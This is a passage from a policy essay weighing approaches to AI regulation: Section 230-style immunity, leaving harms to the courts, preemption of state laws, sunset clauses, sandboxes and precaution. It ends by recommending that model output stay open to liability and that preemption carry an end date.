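However, Thierer relies on lawsuits to correct mistakes after a product is released, and his favourite precedent weakens that remedy. He credits Section 230 with more economic growth than probably any other provision Congress has passed in half a century, but it worked largely by keeping cases like Kenneth Zeran's from succeeding in court. Lawmakers can permit a product without also giving its maker immunity from such lawsuits. The spectrum example also shows the drawbacks of a licensing system, but the state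 AI laws now in force mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, so a company can comply and still launch its product immediately.

### Leave it to the courts

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators usually overreact to new machines and that existing law works better. When passenger lifts appeared, judges applied ordinary negligence rules to them, and legislatures also wrote special ones. Minnesota required licensed lift operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York banned women from operating lifts before 7 a.m. Dickinson gives three reasons to expect similar mistakes with AI: legislators know too little about where the technology is going, large companies shape the rules, and agencies find it hard to update them.

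General law can already handle some AI cases. ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. A court would ask much the same question as it would about a newspaper, whether the company was at fault for publishing a damaging falsehood, and would not need a special theory of machine speech.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that bad statutes persist and spread. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and manufacturers put potentially toxic flame retardants in sofas across the country. They argue that court rulings, by contrast, change gradually as new facts emerge.

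The lift example is less one-sided than Dickinson implies. By Dickinson's own account, special statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which look sensible today. Courts can make lasting mistakes too. Judges across the country followed *Zeran*, a court decision, for decades. Courts also handle some harms better than others. The family of someone hurt in a lift knows which building the lift was in, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new risks to whole systems may need narrow, temporary statutes, so they are not arguing against all AI laws.

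### No immunity for an industry nobody understands

Carson told the Senate in March 2026 that Section 230 was a "meta-law", meaning a law that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. Carson argued that the first meta-law is often the last major law, because it determines who has the power to resist corrections. Once Section 230 gave websites immunity, judges dismissed cases that would have taught them what a careful website does, and anyone who wanted a better law first had to get rid of the old one.

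That is why Carson opposes a broad immunity for AI. Carson would accept overriding state laws in exchange for a federal framework, which could include liability standards that agencies adjust by type of risk, a market for independent auditors, and compulsory insurance that costs more for more capable systems. Insurance would help with the problem in Gans's model because it could cover harm that exceeds a company's own assets. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

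In the worked example, this argument amounts to the claim that the chance of withdrawal is far below 86%. Judges and Congress have begun to narrow Section 230, but only after more than twenty years, too late to help people injured in the meantime.

If Congress doesn't preempt state AI laws, it gives much of the power to the largest states, because national companies often follow the rules of the strictest big market instead of making a separate product for each state. This weakens the idea that Congress can avoid deciding who governs by passing no law on the question. Still, without preemption, several states can try different rules and copy whichever work, which they couldn't do if Congress preempted state laws without setting federal rules.

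### Rules that expire or tighten

Legislators could accept that early rules will be partly wrong and make the mistakes easier to fix. They could add a sunset clause, schedule a review, or write duties that grow with a system's capability. They could also set up a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives a theoretical case for sandboxes. In its model, the regulator charges a fixed fee, lets the firm experiment freely up to a hard limit, and moves that limit only when the regulator itself has learned something. The limit protects against a firm that becomes more confident because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one causes a disaster in 10% of years. After five years without a disaster, the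 chance that it is dangerous is still 37%. A firm that keeps most of the profits and bears few of the losses might still expand.

By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some kind of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to have them for AI. The theory does not show that these sandboxes work. The benefits it predicts depend on a firm limit and a regulator who learns, and a sandbox that only relaxes rules for favoured companies might have neither.

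There is more practical evidence on sunset clauses, and it is mixed. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws studied in the Israeli parliament expired, contrary to the usual belief that legislators renew everything. But there was little sign that legislators were using these laws to run experiments or improve regulation.

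A US ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, and attempts to bring it back failed. But Congress has extended many temporary tax cuts. It gave the 2017 cuts end dates partly to reduce their projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and in 2025 it made most of the cuts for individuals permanent. Tax cuts have millions of beneficiaries who notice when they are about to end. An immunity for AI companies would have fewer but very rich beneficiaries, who would have years to prepare for the renewal vote.

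Supporters also say that sunsets make compromise easier, because opponents get a second chance to object. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested this by having 1,639 American adults read proposed laws, with or without a sunset clause, on drug overdoses or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may behave differently from survey respondents, and neither topic was technology, but the result is a reason not to expect an end date to win much goodwill.

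American states have used sunsets on agencies and regulations since the 1970s. In Texas, a commission reviews each agency and the legislature must vote to keep it. According to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025, and legislators adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. Legislators may also have other motives for such reviews, which a study for the Mercatus Center describes as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature more influence over agencies.

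The Cicero Institute's *New Research* summarises a study of states from 1963 to 2022. Its clearest success was Tennessee, where new regulations expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Output per person there was about $3,000 higher than in a comparison group built from other states. The study also estimates that sunsets on agencies raised output per person by 27 to 60 percent. Reviewing state boards cannot plausibly make a state a quarter richer, so the method is probably picking up other differences between states, which makes the Tennessee figure less convincing too. The study's practical advice is more believable. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* says that sunsets work when legislators are willing to let a rule lapse and must actively choose to renew it, and that otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

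Scheduled reviews are easier to ignore, because the rule stays in force if nobody does the review. British law generally requires departments to review new regulations within five years. In 2021 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's evidence on regulation, found that departments were completing only 40% of these reviews on time (RPC, 2025). In 2025 the committee began naming the late departments publicly, and the backlog fell from over 80 reviews to 47 by December. *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (RPC, 2026) reports that the backlog was still 47 in May. The technology department, which had promised to clear its backlog by April, still had four reviews overdue.

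According to the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, departments face no penalty for skipping a review and have a motive to avoid exposing old mistakes. Australian departments finish nearly all their reviews on time. The prime minister there treats reviews as a priority, and departments expect public embarrassment if they are late. Even when departments finish reviews, RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) says, they too often find a regulation underperforming "and yet nothing changes".

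If duties start or increase at some level of capability, lawmakers don't have to choose a date. But Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, doubts that anyone can write the trigger well. Companies can't plan for a law that relies on an expert panel's judgment, and if the law relies on a specific test, a developer could train a model to score just below the line. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing until some future date. Leicht persuasively cites the EU's AI Act, which was first aimed at particular uses of AI. The EU added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, then had to adjust them as developers changed how they improved their models. Several imperfect triggers would be harder to game than one, since a company would have to stay under limits on computing power, spending and test results at the same time.

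The legal scholar Jacob Gersen studied temporary laws, including those passed after the September 11 attacks. He concluded that such laws should be the norm in certain well-defined areas, though they have a "potential political dark side". Early AI law seems a good candidate for this approach because knowledge about AI is changing quickly. But there is little evidence that sunset clauses or reviews help when nobody has the staff, time or political reason to take them seriously.

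### When harm cannot be undone

All of this assumes there will be something to correct. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI a principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. The principle is that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be irreversible. This is an argument against critics who want to put off regulating catastrophic AI risks until officials know more, which would be too late if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself.

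A small probability of a very large loss can then outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the worked example also included a 1% chance of a loss of 20,000 that no withdrawal could prevent, the permission would be worth about −148 instead of 52. With a 0.01% chance, it would be worth about 50. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100, so two reasonable people could use the same arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions.

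Critics of precaution have good replies too. Almost any technology might have some small chance of a terrible outcome, and delay can also do irreversible harm if someone dies waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. Waiting helps only if something improves in the meantime. In an extension of their speed-limit model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe over time as researchers and governments work on it, which gives a regulator another reason to go slowly. But a country that slows down while developers elsewhere do not may suffer the harms of delay without avoiding much of the danger.

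The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for cheap measures aimed at specific disasters, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons before releasing its files. It gives little reason to restrict a chatbot that sometimes recommends the wrong restaurant. The Rio principle calls for "cost-effective" measures, so a remote possibility of harm is not enough to justify a restriction regardless of its cost.

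### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes from three estimates:

| Position | Chance of withdrawing a bad permission | Cost of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by default | Good enough, through courts and recalls | Very high | Usually recoverable |
| Rely on general law | Better with court rulings than statutes | High | Mostly harm that courts can compensate |
| No immunity or bare preemption | Low once the industry is powerful | Bearable | Injured people with nobody to sue |
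| Provisional rules | Depends on the design | Moderate | Caught in time |
| Precaution | Irrelevant after a catastrophe | Worth paying | Irreversible |

The chance of withdrawal is the easiest of these to study, and evidence from close referendums suggests that it is often well below 86%, though many of the surviving policies may have been worth keeping. That favours Carson over Thierer on immunity, but it does not automatically favour refusing a permission, because refusals tend to last too. The loss from delay depends on the rule, so it makes more sense to ask what a specific immunity or preemption would add than to choose one attitude for all AI policy.

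### Liability for what a model writes

Congress has less reason to rush an immunity for AI-written text than it had for Section 230 in 1996. Chatbots have become very popular even though their makers still don't know whether Section 230 protects them. Withholding an immunity therefore seems to do little harm, at least to large companies. It would mainly hurt start-ups that can't afford to defend against weak lawsuits.

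Several of these positions support leaving AI companies open to liability for harm. Dickinson would apply ordinary defamation and product law, and Gans's model supports making companies pay for harm. Carson wants Congress to state that Section 230 does not cover a model's own output, and worries that lower courts will otherwise follow *Zeran* and extend the immunity. Even Thierer, who admires Section 230, lists courts and common law among the remedies for harmful AI.

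Congress could state that Section 230 does not protect what a company's own model writes. Dickinson might object to a statute about AI, but this one would leave these cases to general law and prevent one early appeals ruling from settling the matter the other way. Section 230 should still protect a site that only hosts what its users made with AI tools, as Carson accepts. If lawsuits then overwhelmed small firms, Congress could protect them from weak claims for a few years. Starting without that protection would also show which lawsuits people bring, and much of that evidence would be lost under a broad immunity.

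### Overriding state laws

Preemption is harder to judge, because uniform rules have a real benefit. A developer with 30 employees can't easily follow 50 sets of requirements, and Dickinson and Frazier consider a patchwork of 50 state laws that are hard to repeal one of the worst outcomes. They also think any federal law should be narrow, supported by evidence and temporary. Leicht opposes a moratorium on state rules because lawmakers might suddenly need to act, and a moratorium would prevent them from doing so. Someone worried about catastrophe would add that each state able to suspend a dangerous model is another chance to stop it.

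These arguments support preemption that covers only the subjects a federal law regulates and ends if the federal duties end. The FRONTIER Act already meets the first condition, and Congress should also restore the three-year limit on preemption from the June draft.

The end date should apply to the preemption and not to the duties. If the duties expired while the preemption stayed in force, companies could escape both federal and state rules by blocking a renewal. If only the preemption expired, states would regain their powers, and companies that wanted uniform rules would have to persuade Congress to renew it. Congress could then ask for something in return, such as stricter audits if the first three years had shown that existing audits missed problems.

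The history of sunset clauses suggests that Congress might renew the preemption at the last minute without looking at the evidence. It could make that less likely by requiring an independent report a year before the deadline and publishing the incident data the report uses. Three years may also be too short for courts to interpret the law, and developers would face some uncertainty near the end, though they would have known the date from the start.
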